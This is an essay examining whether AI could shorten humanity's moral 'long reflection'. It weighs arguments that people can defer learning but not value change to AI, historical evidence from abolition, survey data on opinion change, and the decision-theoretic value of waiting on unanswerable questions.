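A lack of understanding would probably harm moral reflection more than mathematics. People can use a theorem they don't understand, as engineers often do, because they have good grounds for thinking it true. They have weaker grounds for trusting a moral conclusion when no one has a reliable way to check it, so they have more reason to follow the argument themselves.

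The time people need to follow and check AI's reflection grows in proportion to the amount of argument. Suppose AI does 1,000 years of reflection in one year, and people can follow and check the results in a hundredth of the time they would have needed to produce them. They would finish in 11 years, or in 101 years if they needed a tenth of the time. AI could help by summarizing arguments, answering questions and pointing out the few steps everything else depends on, although people would then be relying on its choice of steps.

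People could also save nearly all of this time by accepting AI's conclusions without following the reasons. So how much AI can shorten the reflection depends a good deal on how much of the reasoning people are willing to leave to it.

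## Can people hand over the work of changing their values?

In an essay for Forethought published on 5 November 2026, Stefan Torges argues that people can leave most of their learning to AI, but not their becoming (the work of changing what they value). He thinks proposals for a reflection of weeks or months fail to distinguish the two.

Suppose an AI system works out that fish feel intense pain. Someone who already cares about animals' pain might stop eating fish the same day, without any change in her values. Someone who has never cared about animals' pain could accept the same finding and go on eating fish. It would matter to him only if his values changed.

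Torges thinks large-scale deference to AI would soon become normal for learning, because AI would keep turning out to be right and people who deferred quickly would have an advantage. He gives several reasons why becoming, the work of changing one's values, is different.

### No way of reflecting has special authority

An AI system might try to save someone time by simulating her reflection and reporting the values she would reach. But someone must first decide which kind of reflection to simulate. On this point, Torges relies on Joe Carlsmith's 2021 essay on the limits of idealized values. Carlsmith examines the view that something is valuable for a person if, and because, an idealized version of that person would value it. He finds the view attractive, partly because it explains how people can be wrong about their own values, but he can't find a satisfactory way to specify the ideal version.

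The obvious candidate to take over this work is a fully informed version of oneself. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants a world full of light bouncing between tiny mirrors and can't explain why to anyone with a human brain. Given the choice between creating that world and one full of happy puppies, Carlsmith wouldn't know whether this other self had seen something precious or lost his way. Full information also wouldn't settle conflicts between a person's values if facts alone can't determine what someone should want.

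People could instead use whatever method of reflection they now favor, but many are as torn about methods as they are about values. They could also use the method their idealized selves would choose, but that is circular, and it rules out very little, since a brainwasher could make his victims endorse brainwashing. Carlsmith gives the example of a novel that regularly turns altruists into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or logical errors. Its readers believe it opened their eyes, while an altruist who hasn't read it might call it brainwashing. Whether she ends up an egoist could depend on whether her simulated reflection includes the book.

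The length of the reflection raises the same difficulty. Someone might define his values as whatever ten copies of himself would conclude after 1,000 years. Carlsmith asks why not a hundred copies, or a billion years. Any limit looks arbitrary, because a longer process might catch a mistake.

Different procedures may still agree on a good deal. Carlsmith doubts that many of his possible idealized selves would want to torture cats or eat as many bricks as they could. An AI system could simulate thousands of procedures and identify what nearly all of them ruled out. Torges holds that even if they all agreed, he would learn only what he would eventually conclude, and he could still ask why that should bind him now. That seems right, but someone deciding whether to delay an irreversible step would have enough reason to wait if nearly every simulated version of her regretted taking the step, even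 if their conclusions didn't bind her.

### Hearing the answer doesn't change the person

Torges argues that even once a procedure has been chosen, people's values change only when they go through the reflection themselves. An AI system's report of where reflection would lead is just one more thing for them to consider. Suppose an AI system scans his brain, runs the simulations and tells him that with more reflection he would come to value maximizing a particular crystalline structure. He doesn't value that structure now, and hearing the news doesn't make him value it. The same goes for a report that he would give up his desire for revenge, or accept a moral truth requiring him to replace everything he loves with supercomputers full of extremely happy beings.

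He compares this to what the philosopher L. A. Paul calls a transformative experience. According to *Précis of “Transformative Experience”* (Paul, 2019), such an experience changes a person in two connected ways. It teaches her what something is like, which no description could have taught her, and it changes what she cares about or how she defines herself.

Paul's main example is an offer to become a vampire. A friend who has already accepted knows you well and is sure you would be happy too, but he admits that only vampires can understand what is valuable about it. Becoming a parent is a real case. Other parents can describe what it was like for them, but a childless woman can't know in advance what it would be like for her, so she can't decide on that basis. Paul suggests that she ask instead whether she wants to discover who she would become. Torges thinks simulations can't remove the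 problem, because anyone who fully had the missing knowledge would already have changed.

Paul's work supports the claim that nobody can do the changing for someone else, but it gives weaker support to Torges's claim that becoming happens on the timescale of a human life, or arguably of generations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes love as changing people gradually, but also discusses surgery that gives someone a new sense, which might change a life much faster. According to the John Templeton Foundation, Paul and a colleague, Xie, have worked on a survey of parents before and after a birth to see whether they feel they learned something profound that only the experience could teach. Surveys like this could also show how quickly people's values change.

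The line between learning and becoming may be less sharp than Torges suggests. Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) treats becoming someone, such as a parent or a lover of music, as a process of learning new values. A good teacher can help a student love music sooner than she would alone. Torges allows AI a similar role, in which it encourages and warns people as a mentor, coach or friend would, while they do the changing themselves. AI might therefore speed up becoming somewhat, though probably by far less than a thousandfold.

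People would also need to tell a mentor from a manipulator. Torges says they would have to look at the means of influence and the quality of the relationship. They can't rely on whether their new values seem better to them, since a successful manipulator would make sure they did. Carlsmith thinks that philosophers poorly understand which kinds of influence respect a person's autonomy, and that systematic manipulation of humans by AI would be an existential catastrophe.

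A more direct objection is that what people would want on reflection gives them a reason to act now. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) gives the example of someone about to drink a liquid that she doesn't know is poisoned. She has reason not to drink it because she wouldn't want to if she knew. But she already wants to avoid poison and lacks only a fact, whereas Torges has no present desire that the crystals would satisfy. His revenge example is closer to the poison, because a vengeful person may already want a good life without realizing that revenge is getting in the way. AI could shorten a civilization's reflection a great deal if most of its moral questions are like the poison, but it can help less the more of them are like the crystals.

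### Can a prediction make the choice?

An AI system could also predict what a person will actually choose. Torges argues that this wouldn't speed up her reflection either, because hearing the prediction can affect the choice. Let f(p) be what she does after hearing prediction p. The prediction is accurate only if f(p) = p, which leaves three possibilities:

- Exactly one prediction would come true. Either she would have made that choice anyway, or hearing the prediction caused her to make it.
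- No prediction would come true, perhaps because she defies whatever she hears. The AI system then can't tell her anything true about her choice.
- Several predictions would come true. Perhaps she would grow cynical if told that she will, and generous if told that she will. The AI system then makes the choice for her when it picks a prediction.

This argument works for predictions of what a person will do, but not for reports of what she would have done. Suppose an AI system tells her that, if it had told her nothing, she would have reflected for ten years and then decided to leave distant galaxies empty. The report stays true whatever she does next, and acting on it today would save her ten years. Torges could answer that she would be acting on values she doesn't hold yet, but that repeats his point about the crystals, so his argument about prediction adds less than it first seems to.

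### Would knowing the moral truth be enough?

Torges accepts that AI could help people discover and learn moral facts faster, if such facts exist, but argues that people would still have to care about them. He is anticipating a moral realist who might reply that the values at the end of a good reflection are correct, so anyone who knows them can act on them. Learning a moral fact would be enough only if grasping it were overwhelmingly motivating in itself. Motivational internalism holds that moral judgments motivate by their nature, but on its weaker forms other desires can outweigh that motivation, so people would still have to do some of the work of changing their values.

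Some people do seem ready to act on whatever they learn is right. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* describes an imaginary person, Alice, who wants to do whatever is best and would change her behavior if she learned that something else was better. An environmentalist who cares about forests, and not about doing what is best as such, might keep protecting forests even after learning that something else was better. Bentham's Bulldog, who gives the environmentalist example, thinks few people believe in objective moral facts without caring about them.

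But the same essay gives reasons to doubt that many people are like Alice. Bentham's Bulldog expects most people to ignore an AI system that tells them wild animals' suffering matters enormously, just as people who conclude that eating meat is wrong rarely change their behavior. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* adds that people may deliberately avoid reflection that threatens their identity or self-interest. So even if AI discovered the moral truth in a month, most people's values might not change.

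Bentham's Bulldog concludes that carefully tested AI should eventually make most of the important decisions. That would save time by bypassing people's values rather than improving them.

### Deferring to AI as people defer to experts

People already rely on doctors and engineers without following their reasoning. Torges anticipates this comparison too, and accepts that it holds for learning. Many philosophers think morality is different. If a well-informed friend tells you that a company uses forced labor, you can sensibly take her word and boycott the company. It seems odder to believe that eating meat is wrong only because someone trustworthy said so, without knowing why it would be wrong. Philosophers call this pure moral deference and disagree about what is wrong with it. The problem may be that there are no moral experts, that nobody can identify them, or that a good person needs to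 understand the reasons for what she does.

Even so, people seem fairly willing to take moral advice from AI. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026), participants consulted a language model that backed its moral recommendation with good reasons, no reasons or absurd ones. Good reasons were no more persuasive than no reasons, although absurd ones may have weakened the advice. Participants also seemed to judge each response on its own, without relying on the model's past performance. Torges expects deference to spread because AI will keep proving right, but people may defer before AI has built up that record.

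People can also act on an AI's advice without coming to share its view. A government could postpone a space settlement because an AI advised it, even if no minister found the argument convincing. This may be enough when the government can reverse the step.

Permanently handing over control is harder to justify. Torges points out that he would still have to decide which AI system to hand control to. One might build the crystals he would come to value, another might follow moral facts he dislikes, and a third might serve his present values. AI can tell him which system he would choose after more reflection, but he would still have to decide whether to accept that answer.

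### People who live faster

Torges discusses simulations that report back to a person, but not a society of digital people. This may be the most serious gap in his argument.

Even if becoming requires living through the change, it could take much less than a lifetime of calendar time. Nobody can emulate a human brain yet, but suppose engineers could copy a woman's brain in enough detail to run it as software, and the resulting person lived a thousand times as fast as people do now. She could live through 80 years of friendships, work, mistakes and regrets in about 29 days. A whole society of such people could have a thousand years of shared history in one calendar year.

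Torges's partial answer is that the being who comes out of a simulation is someone else, so letting that being decide for him would be like asking a wise friend to make all his decisions. This is a good reply if he stays outside while a copy reflects, but it is less convincing if he becomes the digital person himself, since philosophers disagree about whether he would survive the change. People who had always been digital wouldn't face this problem, because they would be living their own lives.

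The speed would be less help to people who stayed biological. If half of humanity became digital, that half would have a thousand more years of experience after one calendar year. Their values might be excellent by their own standards, but everyone else would have changed very little and would have to decide whether to defer to them, just as with AI. So a whole civilization could shorten becoming to months only if nearly everyone lived that fast. Choosing to become digital would also be a transformative choice of the kind Paul describes, which people couldn't fully assess beforehand.

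The fast lives would also have to be full ones. A digital person who spent those 29 days alone in a simulated library would have done 80 years of thinking without raising a child or learning to live with people who disagreed with her.

### Changing institutions instead of people

A civilization can change what it does without changing every citizen's values. For example, a parliament can abolish the death penalty while most voters still support it. Torges writes mainly about one person's values and doesn't consider this possibility.

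Bentham's Bulldog proposes a deal in which humans would control the solar system and a large share of resources, while morally reflective AI systems would decide how to use the rest of the universe. Most people care much more about what happens near Earth than about distant galaxies, so they might accept this without changing their values much.

The deal would also ease one of Torges's worries about handing over control. He expects that after thousands of years of reflection, his future self would want a world he doesn't understand or care about, and that he would have to live in it with the values he has now. If that future self controlled only distant galaxies, he wouldn't have to live there.

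But people might not accept every result. Bentham's Bulldog admits that most people would be horrified if the best use of distant galaxies turned out to be something like a huge population with lives barely worth living. People would also have to agree to the deal while they still held their original values. Institutions can reduce the number of people whose values need to change, but they make their designers' values matter more.

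### The length is a choice

Bentham's Bulldog argues that strange future values aren't a drawback specific to handing over control, because values will drift a long way over time anyway unless someone locks them in. But when values change over 3,000 years, the people living in each century have mostly grown up with that century's values. If AI compressed the same change into a few months, people alive today would get the resulting world without the experiences that might have led them to want it.

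Torges therefore sees the length of the reflection as a choice. MacAskill's earlier essay for Forethought left open whether it would take months or thousands of years, and Torges argues that it can take months only if people hand almost all of it to AI. He thinks they will have good reason to hand over the learning once AI has proved reliable. Handing over the becoming would give their future selves authority over the entire future, and he isn't convinced that this would be right.

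As a middle option, people could let AI do most of the learning but change their values themselves. If that change takes as long as Torges suggests, the reflection would last somewhere between several decades and a few centuries. Torges's argument is a good reason to doubt that months would be enough for people who want to change their own values. It is much weaker support for a reflection of 10,000 years, unless later generations can keep learning things about value that earlier ones couldn't.

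## Do some questions of value need generations of lived experience?

According to the argument from lived experience, some moral knowledge comes only from living under an arrangement and seeing what it does to people, so later generations can keep learning things about value that earlier ones couldn't have worked out by thinking.

### What thinking might miss

Suppose a civilization considers raising all children in households of twenty adults. Philosophers could list the arguments in an afternoon, and researchers could interview the first children when they turned ten. But it would take decades to learn what kind of parents those children became, and longer to learn whether anyone cared for them in old age. If they had children at 30, and those children lived to 80, it would take 110 years to see the effects on the whole lives of two generations. The arrangement might also badly harm a few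 people whom everyone else found it convenient to ignore.

John Stuart Mill defended "experiments of living" in *On Liberty* (1859). He thought people need discussion as well as experience to correct their mistakes, because they have to argue about what an experience shows. He also held that people can't grasp the full meaning of many truths without personal experience.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues in *The Quest for Free Labor* (2014) that people can test moral principles by living under them, and that these tests are more likely to correct bias when everyone affected helps to design and interpret them. On this view, a thousand clever people or AI systems thinking about the twenty-adult household would be missing some of the evidence.

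A commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* similarly argues that people have "ethical data" only about what they have lived through, so their intuitions about very different situations are like a trend line extended far beyond the data. The commenter gives the example of a teenager who is sure she wants to be a doctor, trains for over ten years, and finds in her first month at work that she hates it.

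None of this implies a particular length of time. Mill comes closest to giving one when he says that persecution can extinguish a true opinion many times, but that "in the course of ages" people will rediscover it until it reappears at a favorable moment. That could take a very long time, but the wait would be mostly for the right conditions rather than for evidence.

### From the Germantown petition to abolition

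The movement against slavery in Britain and America is the best-known case of slow moral change, and its dates show where the time went.

| Year | Event | Years since the petition |
|---|---|---|
| 1688 | Four settlers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, petition their fellow Quakers against slavery | 0 |
| 1776 | Philadelphia's Quakers forbid members to own slaves | 88 |
| 1780 | Pennsylvania passes a gradual abolition law | 92 |
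| 1787 | Campaigners in London found a society to abolish the slave trade | 99 |
| 1807 | Britain and the United States each pass a law against the Atlantic slave trade | 119 |
| 1833 | Parliament votes to abolish slavery in most of the British Empire | 145 |
| 1865 | The United States abolishes slavery by constitutional amendment | 177 |

The four petitioners already had the main moral argument. They appealed to the Golden Rule and said it applied whatever a person's descent or color. The local Quaker meeting passed the petition to a higher meeting, which passed it to the highest, and that meeting declined to judge the matter.

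So almost none of the 177 years went into finding the central argument. Persuading one religious community, whose members already accepted the Golden Rule, took 88 years. The organized British campaign then needed 20 years to end the slave trade and another 26 to pass a law against slavery itself, and abolition in the United States took a civil war.

Anderson (2015) concludes from the American antislavery movement that arguments like the Golden Rule largely failed to overcome biases entrenched by racism and inequality. *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), a Prindle Institute podcast episode about this work, explains that answering the moral question of slavery took many years and many kinds of people, and that the inquiry involved action as well as talk.

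People did later learn some things that the petitioners couldn't have known. Defenders of slavery predicted that freed people wouldn't work without compulsion. Anderson writes that every society that ended slavery, including Haiti, Jamaica and the United States, then experimented with free labor, and that freed people shaped the idea of freedom by contesting the terms of their work. But these lessons didn't take centuries. The 1833 law required most freed adults in the Caribbean to work for their former owners as "apprentices" for up to six years, but the apprentices and their allies objected so strongly that the system ended after four.

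The case therefore gives only partial support to the argument from lived experience. Hearing from the people harmed by an arrangement was essential, but those in power could have listened to them in 1688. Enslaved people in the French colony that became Haiti didn't need generations of experience to learn that slavery was wrong. They rose up in 1791 and by 1793 had forced the local authorities to declare emancipation.

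The historian Christopher Brown would start counting the years of moral reflection on slavery much earlier. According to 80,000 Hours, which interviewed him for its podcast, Brown argues that people questioned slavery in many civilizations, but that no lasting and successful moral campaign against it existed before the British movement of the 1700s. If abolition had been inevitable, he would expect several independent movements to have appeared.

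Brown's point makes waiting look both more valuable and less reliable. If we count 4,000 years of slavery before the first successful campaign against it, and assume that the chance of one was the same every year, the 95% confidence interval for the average wait is about 1,100 to 158,000 years. The range is so wide because we can't estimate a rate well from a single success. The chance probably wasn't constant, since printing, wealth and religious dissent may all have raised it.

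### Do people change their minds, or do generations replace them?

In 1972, when the General Social Survey began tracking American opinion, more than 40% of adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later this view was so rare that the survey dropped the question. The people who had held it had either changed their minds or died.

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, tested two models of how adults' views develop. In one, a person's answer to a question at time t is their previous answer plus a lasting revision:

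yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + vₜ

In the other, each person has a settled view U, and their answers vary around it without moving it:

yₜ = U + vₜ

The same people answered the survey three times over four years, which lets researchers compare the models. If revisions last, a person's second answer should predict the third better than the first does, but if views are settled, both should predict it equally well.

For example, 2,259 people said in each of three interviews whether a woman pregnant from rape should be able to have a legal abortion, and 257 of them changed their answer between the first and second. If those changes were only noise, about 129 of them would have kept their new answer in the third. But 147 did, which is evidence of a lasting change in only about 18 people, or less than 1% of the sample.

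Kiley and Vaisey applied this method to 183 questions about attitudes and behavior, using answers from 2006 to 2014. They found no evidence of lasting change on 75 of them. On most questions, less than 1% of people seemed to make a lasting change over two years, and the share was never above 5%. On a few questions, including whether most people can be trusted, people showed lasting change only up to age 30. These results mostly support the view that societies change as generations replace each other.

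Small changes can still add up. If 1% of adults changed their minds every two years, all in the same direction, opinion would move 20 percentage points in 40 years without anyone dying. The method also can't detect a shift that moves everyone's answers equally, and four years may be too short to catch important changes. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) points to growing evidence from longer studies that people's attitudes change after major life transitions. This fits the argument from lived experience quite well, because the transitions are experiences rather than arguments.

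Gay rights were the clearest exception in Kiley and Vaisey's data, with signs of lasting change on all six questions. In *Changing Attitudes Toward Same-Sex Marriage*, Lee and Mutz (2018) conclude that opinion on same-sex marriage moved too fast for generational replacement to be the only cause. Dawn Baunach estimated that replacement accounted for about a third of the change. Rosenfeld reports that support grew by an average of 1.76 percentage points a year. In *Moving a Mountain*, he also recalls that only a few years earlier many scholars had thought legal same-sex marriage so unlikely that campaigning for it might backfire, which shows that even experts can badly misjudge how much longer a moral change will take.

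Opinion on legalizing marijuana also changed a lot, but Kiley and Vaisey attribute that change mainly to generational replacement. Longer lives would affect the two cases very differently.

Suppose adults live from 20 to 80, so that one in 60 is replaced each year, and the new adults are 35 points more favorable to some change than the people who die. Replacement then moves opinion by about 0.6 points a year, roughly a third of Rosenfeld's figure. If adult life lasted 600 years instead of 60, replacement would move opinion by 0.06 points a year. The table shows how long a 30-point shift would take if persuasion continued at the same rate.

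| Source of change | 60-year adult lives | 600-year adult lives |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion and replacement, as with same-sex marriage | 17 years | 24 years |
| Replacement alone | 51 years | 514 years |

A civilization that cured ageing before reflecting on its values could therefore slow its own moral change tenfold on any issue where adults rarely change their minds. But its people could also live under several social arrangements and compare them from memory. Whether that helps depends on whether a 300-year-old can still revise her views, which is unknown because nobody has lived that long.

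### What happens when a leading scientist dies

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up familiar with it. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested a version of this idea using 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at a median age of 61. It compared the small fields they had worked in with similar fields whose eminent scientists had not died.

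After a star scientist died, their former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the field, while people who had never worked with the star published 8.6% more. These outsiders' output of papers in the top 1% by citations rose by about 38%, while their output of rarely cited papers didn't grow. The effects grew over time, and within five years the outsiders had fully offset the collaborators' decline.

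Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a leading figure in the field. The stars don't seem to have kept them away by controlling money or journals. The evidence also doesn't show that the stars were wrong or refused to change their minds, and the paper mentions earlier studies that found little support for the idea that older scientists are slower to accept revolutionary theories.

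They warn against applying the results even to other sciences, so the results are only suggestive about ethics. Still, the results suggest that a death can open up a field within years, before a new generation grows up. If the obstacle is deference to a famous person, retirement might work nearly as well as death, so a civilization of very long-lived people might get some of the same benefit by making its leading thinkers step aside from time to time.

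### How fast do moral arguments spread?

Kimmo Eriksson and Pontus Strimling developed a theory of which moral opinions spread and how quickly, and *Global directions of change in moral norms* (Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues, 2025) tested it with surveys from 94 societies. The theory assumes that arguments about harm, fairness and liberty can persuade almost anyone, while arguments about loyalty, authority and purity persuade only moral conservatives. An opinion has an "argument advantage" if people can defend it better than its opposite with arguments about harm, fairness and liberty. Such an opinion should spread first among liberals and later among conservatives, who hear it more often as more liberals adopt it.

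In a population made up entirely of liberals, the model reduces to a simple equation. If x is the share of people who hold the favored opinion, then in each period:

change in x = d × s × a × x(1 − x)

Here d is the chance that someone hears another person's argument, s is the chance that a relevant argument persuades them, and a is the size of the argument advantage. The opinion spreads slowly at first because few people argue for it, then quickly, then slowly again once few people are left to persuade.

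Strimling and colleagues measured argument advantages by asking 965 people in Greece and the United States which arguments supported each side of 33 issues. These scores correlated at 0.63 with how opinion had changed around the world. Acceptance of homosexuality changed fastest. The odds that a person accepted it grew about 1.9-fold each decade.

We can use their rates to estimate how long an opinion would take to grow from 10% to 90% support if the rate never changed.

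| Opinion | Argument advantage (−1 to 1) | Growth in odds per decade | Years from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality can be justified | 0.57 | 1.9-fold | About 70 |
| Divorce can be justified | 0.44 | 1.5-fold | About 110 |
| Euthanasia can be justified | 0.19 | 1.35-fold | About 150 |
| Abortion can be justified | 0.20 | 1.3-fold | About 160 |
| A woman may choose to be a single parent | 0.43 | 1.3-fold | About 190 |

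These are the times an opinion takes to spread when people already know the arguments for it. The theory treats the arguments as fixed, so nobody in the model discovers new ones. Still, the times are decades or a couple of centuries, not millennia, and are close to the 177 years from the Germantown petition to American abolition.

The theory is also fairly good at forecasting. *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change* (Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson, 2022) tested how well the theory would have predicted American opinion on 63 questions in 2018, using data up to 2010. Its typical error was about 4.5 percentage points, compared with 5.3 for extending past trends and 6.7 for assuming no change. Over two years, the theory did no better than extending the trends.

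The theory can be badly wrong about particular issues, however. It predicted growing support for giving legal immigrants the same rights as citizens, but support fell. Strimling and colleagues suggest that people were responding to rising immigration, which the theory ignores. Opinion should also change slowly on divided issues. Stockholm University's *New scientific model can predict moral and political development*, an account of the group's earlier study of 74 issues, quotes Strimling as saying that opinion on euthanasia changes slowly because there are powerful arguments on both sides.

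The model describes change within a generation, but it may conflict less than it seems to with Kiley and Vaisey's finding that adults rarely change their opinions. When half of people accept abortion, growth at the rate in the table moves opinion by about 7 percentage points a decade. Lasting changes in 1% of people every two years would account for up to 5 of those points, if all the changes went the same way, and generational replacement could account for the rest.

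If the model is right, AI could speed up moral change just by exposing people to more arguments. A tenfold increase in d would cut 70 years to 7. But the model assumes that people stay equally persuadable however often they hear an argument, which seems doubtful. The same increase would spread whichever opinion was easier to defend in terms of harm, fairness and liberty, whether or not it was correct.

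### Are human flaws the bottleneck?

In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Dai argues that people's main problem is their own flaws. He thinks the phrase "long reflection" wrongly suggests that it is a lack of time to think. People have no workable moral framework, are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy, and don't realize how bad they are. They compete for status, often without admitting it, and in most places don't reward each other for careful thought. Flattery, hero worship and plausible philosophical arguments can lead them badly astray. Dai chose these flaws because they seem hard to fix even with help from AI or more intelligent people.

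If Dai is right, a thousand years of thinking by people with these flaws might achieve little. He still wants a long process, because over a very long time humans have "seemingly, mysteriously" made progress on the same flaws. He hopes to protect the conditions that allowed this progress and to prevent anyone from permanently derailing it.

Ord replied that this is "pretty much exactly" how he sees the long reflection, and that Dai's list is a useful guide to what people would need to fix during it. He isn't fully convinced by the list, and isn't sure what exactly it means to say that humans are bad at philosophy. Ord would put safety first and reflection second, but Dai doubts that people this flawed could be safe until they have largely corrected themselves. Ord expects traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them.

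If the flaws were corrected "mysteriously," we can't say whether another thousand years would correct more of them. One commenter denies any mystery and credits technology, arguing that machines made slavery less useful to the rich and television gave famous people more reason to avoid looking cruel. The commenter thinks most people's values have barely changed, citing the treatment of animals. On that account, further moral progress would depend on which machines people build next, and a civilization that delayed radical technologies might also delay its own moral improvement.

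### Was the slow change learning?

Hanson offers a broader version of this doubt. In *Testing Moral Progress*, he argues that rising wealth explains the pattern of changing values much better than the world slowly learning moral truth does. In *Moral Progress Is Not Like STEM Progress*, he adds that the moral arguments people cite today look much like those known long ago, whereas new statistical methods visibly change what people do. He thinks this difference fits better with people using moral arguments to justify what they were going to do anyway.

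The Germantown petition supports part of Hanson's case, because its central argument was already old in 1688. The surveys give grounds for a similar doubt. Strimling and colleagues found that people worldwide are becoming more accepting of keeping money they find, which few would call moral progress.

Anderson accepts that the old arguments mostly failed, but draws a different conclusion. In *The Social Epistemology of Morality* (2013), she asks how anyone can know that the consensus against slavery was a case of learning without assuming that present opinion is correct. In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress* (2023), she answers that we can look at how the change happened. If people changed their norms because they reduced a bias or learned from an experiment in living, that is a reason to think the new norms are better.

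By this test, abolition was partly learning. Freed people gained a say in what freedom meant, and abolition tested the predictions of slavery's defenders. But much of the delay looks more like self-interest than slow learning. Pennsylvania's 1780 law freed nobody who was already enslaved, and it made children born to enslaved mothers work until they were 28. In 1833 Parliament set aside £20 million to compensate the owners and nothing for the people they had enslaved. To move faster than this, a civilization would need a way to stop the people who profit from an arrangement from deciding how long it lasts, rather than more generations.

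### Could many experiments replace many generations?

A civilization could also save time by trying several arrangements at once. When the British law took effect in 1834, Antigua and Bermuda skipped the apprenticeship period and freed everyone immediately, while Jamaica and Barbados kept the apprenticeship. In 1837 American abolitionists sent James Thome and Horace Kimball to Antigua, Barbados and Jamaica to compare the results. In a few months they could learn what they could have learned from a single island only if it had tried the policies one after another.

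Simulation might save more time. A society of digital people who lived a thousand times as fast could try out the twenty-adult household for 110 years in about 40 days. But if those people could suffer, a cruel arrangement would harm them as much as it would harm anyone else. If AI only predicted the results without creating anyone who lived through them, it would be extrapolating beyond the data, and the civilization would still need to check the predictions against at least a few real lives.

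Running experiments side by side saves no time when each one depends on the results of the last. At 110 years a round, 1,000 years of reflection would allow nine rounds and 10,000 years about ninety. Nobody has estimated how many rounds the deep questions need, but anyone who argues for 10,000 years on the grounds that we need lived experience has to explain what the tenth round, or the fiftieth, would reveal that the earlier ones had not.

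Many rounds could also be much shorter. The Caribbean apprenticeship lasted four years because the people it harmed could say it was harming them and had allies in London. A civilization needs the full 110 years only to observe effects that take a lifetime to appear, such as how a childhood in a twenty-adult household affects people in old age.

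## Do unanswerable questions gain anything from waiting?

More experience would not help answer a question that no experience could settle. Torges suggests that how the universe was created may be such a question. If the deep questions of value are like that, a civilization could wait 10,000 years and be no closer to answering them.

### How a question can resist reflection

A question can be unanswerable for quite different reasons, and population ethics has a plausible example of each:

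- It may have no answer. Suppose someone asks whether existing is better for a person than never existing would have been. Some philosophers think nothing could make either answer true, because someone who never exists has no level of welfare to compare.
- It may have an answer that no evidence could reveal. On the average view, which ranks worlds by their average welfare, adding a happy person improves the world only if she is happier than average. The average includes any beings so far away that their light will never reach us. There is a fact about how happy they are, but nobody here can discover it.
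- People may be able to settle it only by choosing. Critical-level theorists have to say how high their welfare threshold is. If no argument favors 2 over 3, further argument won't help, but people can still pick a number and act on it.

Philosophers dispute all of these examples. A realist could say that a correct threshold exists but nobody has found it yet. It is hard to tell from the debate who is right, because people would keep disagreeing either way.

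### Why waiting might be worthless

The argument against waiting comes from decision theory. The value of information to a decision maker is how much better she can expect to do with it than without it. If nothing she could learn would change her choice, the information has no value to her.

Totalists score the earlier world of a trillion people at plus one trillion, while critical-level theorists with a threshold of 2 score it at minus one trillion. Suppose a civilization that is 60% confident in totalism can either create this world or leave the galaxy empty, which scores zero. Creating it has an expected value of 0.2 trillion, so the civilization would go ahead. If it could first learn which theory was correct, it would create the world only if totalism was true, and its expected value would rise to 0.6 trillion.

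The answer would therefore be worth 0.4 trillion. If waiting had a 5% chance of producing the answer, waiting would be worth 5% of that, or 20 billion. If it had no chance, waiting would be worth nothing, and any loss from delay would be too high.

Even an answerable question may not be worth waiting for. In *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?*, Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears (2020) argue that people may already know enough to make good choices about climate policy without knowing exactly how to value changes in population size, and that further progress in population ethics might not make much difference. This is less likely to be true of settling galaxies, where a totalist and a critical-level theorist could favor opposite choices.

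The argument is sound if the civilization knows no answer will come, but people are poor at judging this in advance. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that nobody would ever learn the chemical composition of the stars. About 25 years later, Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen identified elements in the Sun from its light.

Mathematicians have made the opposite mistake, expecting to answer a question that their axioms could not settle. In 1878 Georg Cantor conjectured that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of points on a line. In 1963, 85 years later, Paul Cohen completed the proof that the standard axioms of set theory can neither prove nor refute this. Anyone who still wants an answer has to argue for new axioms.

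Reflection can also make an unanswerable question irrelevant. The happiness of unreachable beings matters to the decision about adding a person only if something like the average view is correct. *Population Ethics*, a chapter of an online introduction to utilitarianism, points out that almost everyone thinks our world of about 8 billion people is better than a world containing one person with slightly higher welfare. The average view implies that the one-person world is better. People who reject the view for that reason no longer need to know how happy the unreachable beings are.

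### When should a civilization give up?

A long failure to answer a question is some evidence that it is unanswerable. How strong that evidence is depends on how quickly people would have expected to answer it otherwise. Let p be the chance the civilization initially gives to the question being answerable, and P(T) the chance that T years of reflection would settle it if it is. After T years without an answer, the chance that it is answerable falls to:

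A(T) = p(1 − P(T)) / (p(1 − P(T)) + 1 − p)

The table starts from p = 50% and uses two of the illustrative returns curves: the constant-chance curve with an average of 200 years, and the unknown-difficulty curve with a range of 10 to 100,000 years.

| Years without an answer | Chance it is answerable, constant chance | Chance it is answerable, unknown difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 27% | 40% |
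| 500 | 7.6% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 0.7% | 33% |
| 10,000 | Effectively 0% | 20% |

On the constant-chance curve, the civilization could reasonably give up on the question within a few centuries. After a thousand years on the other curve, it would still think the question had a one in three chance of being answerable, and after ten thousand years, a one in five chance.

Another century of reflection on a question may not be worthwhile even if the question quite likely has an answer. If its difficulty is unknown and the first millennium yields no answer, the chance of finding one in the next century is only 0.7%, because any answer would most likely come much later. The chance over the 9,000 years after that first millennium is about 17%. After 10,000 years without an answer, the chance of finding one in the next century is less than 0.1%.

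The civilization's confidence that a question is answerable also depends on how confident it was at the start. If it began at 90%, it would still be 82% confident after 1,000 years without an answer on the unknown-difficulty curve, but only 6% confident on the constant-chance curve. It also wouldn't know which curve applied. If it began at 50% and thought the two curves equally likely, its confidence would fall to 20% after 1,000 years, and nearly all of that 20% would come from the possibility that the unknown-difficulty curve applied.

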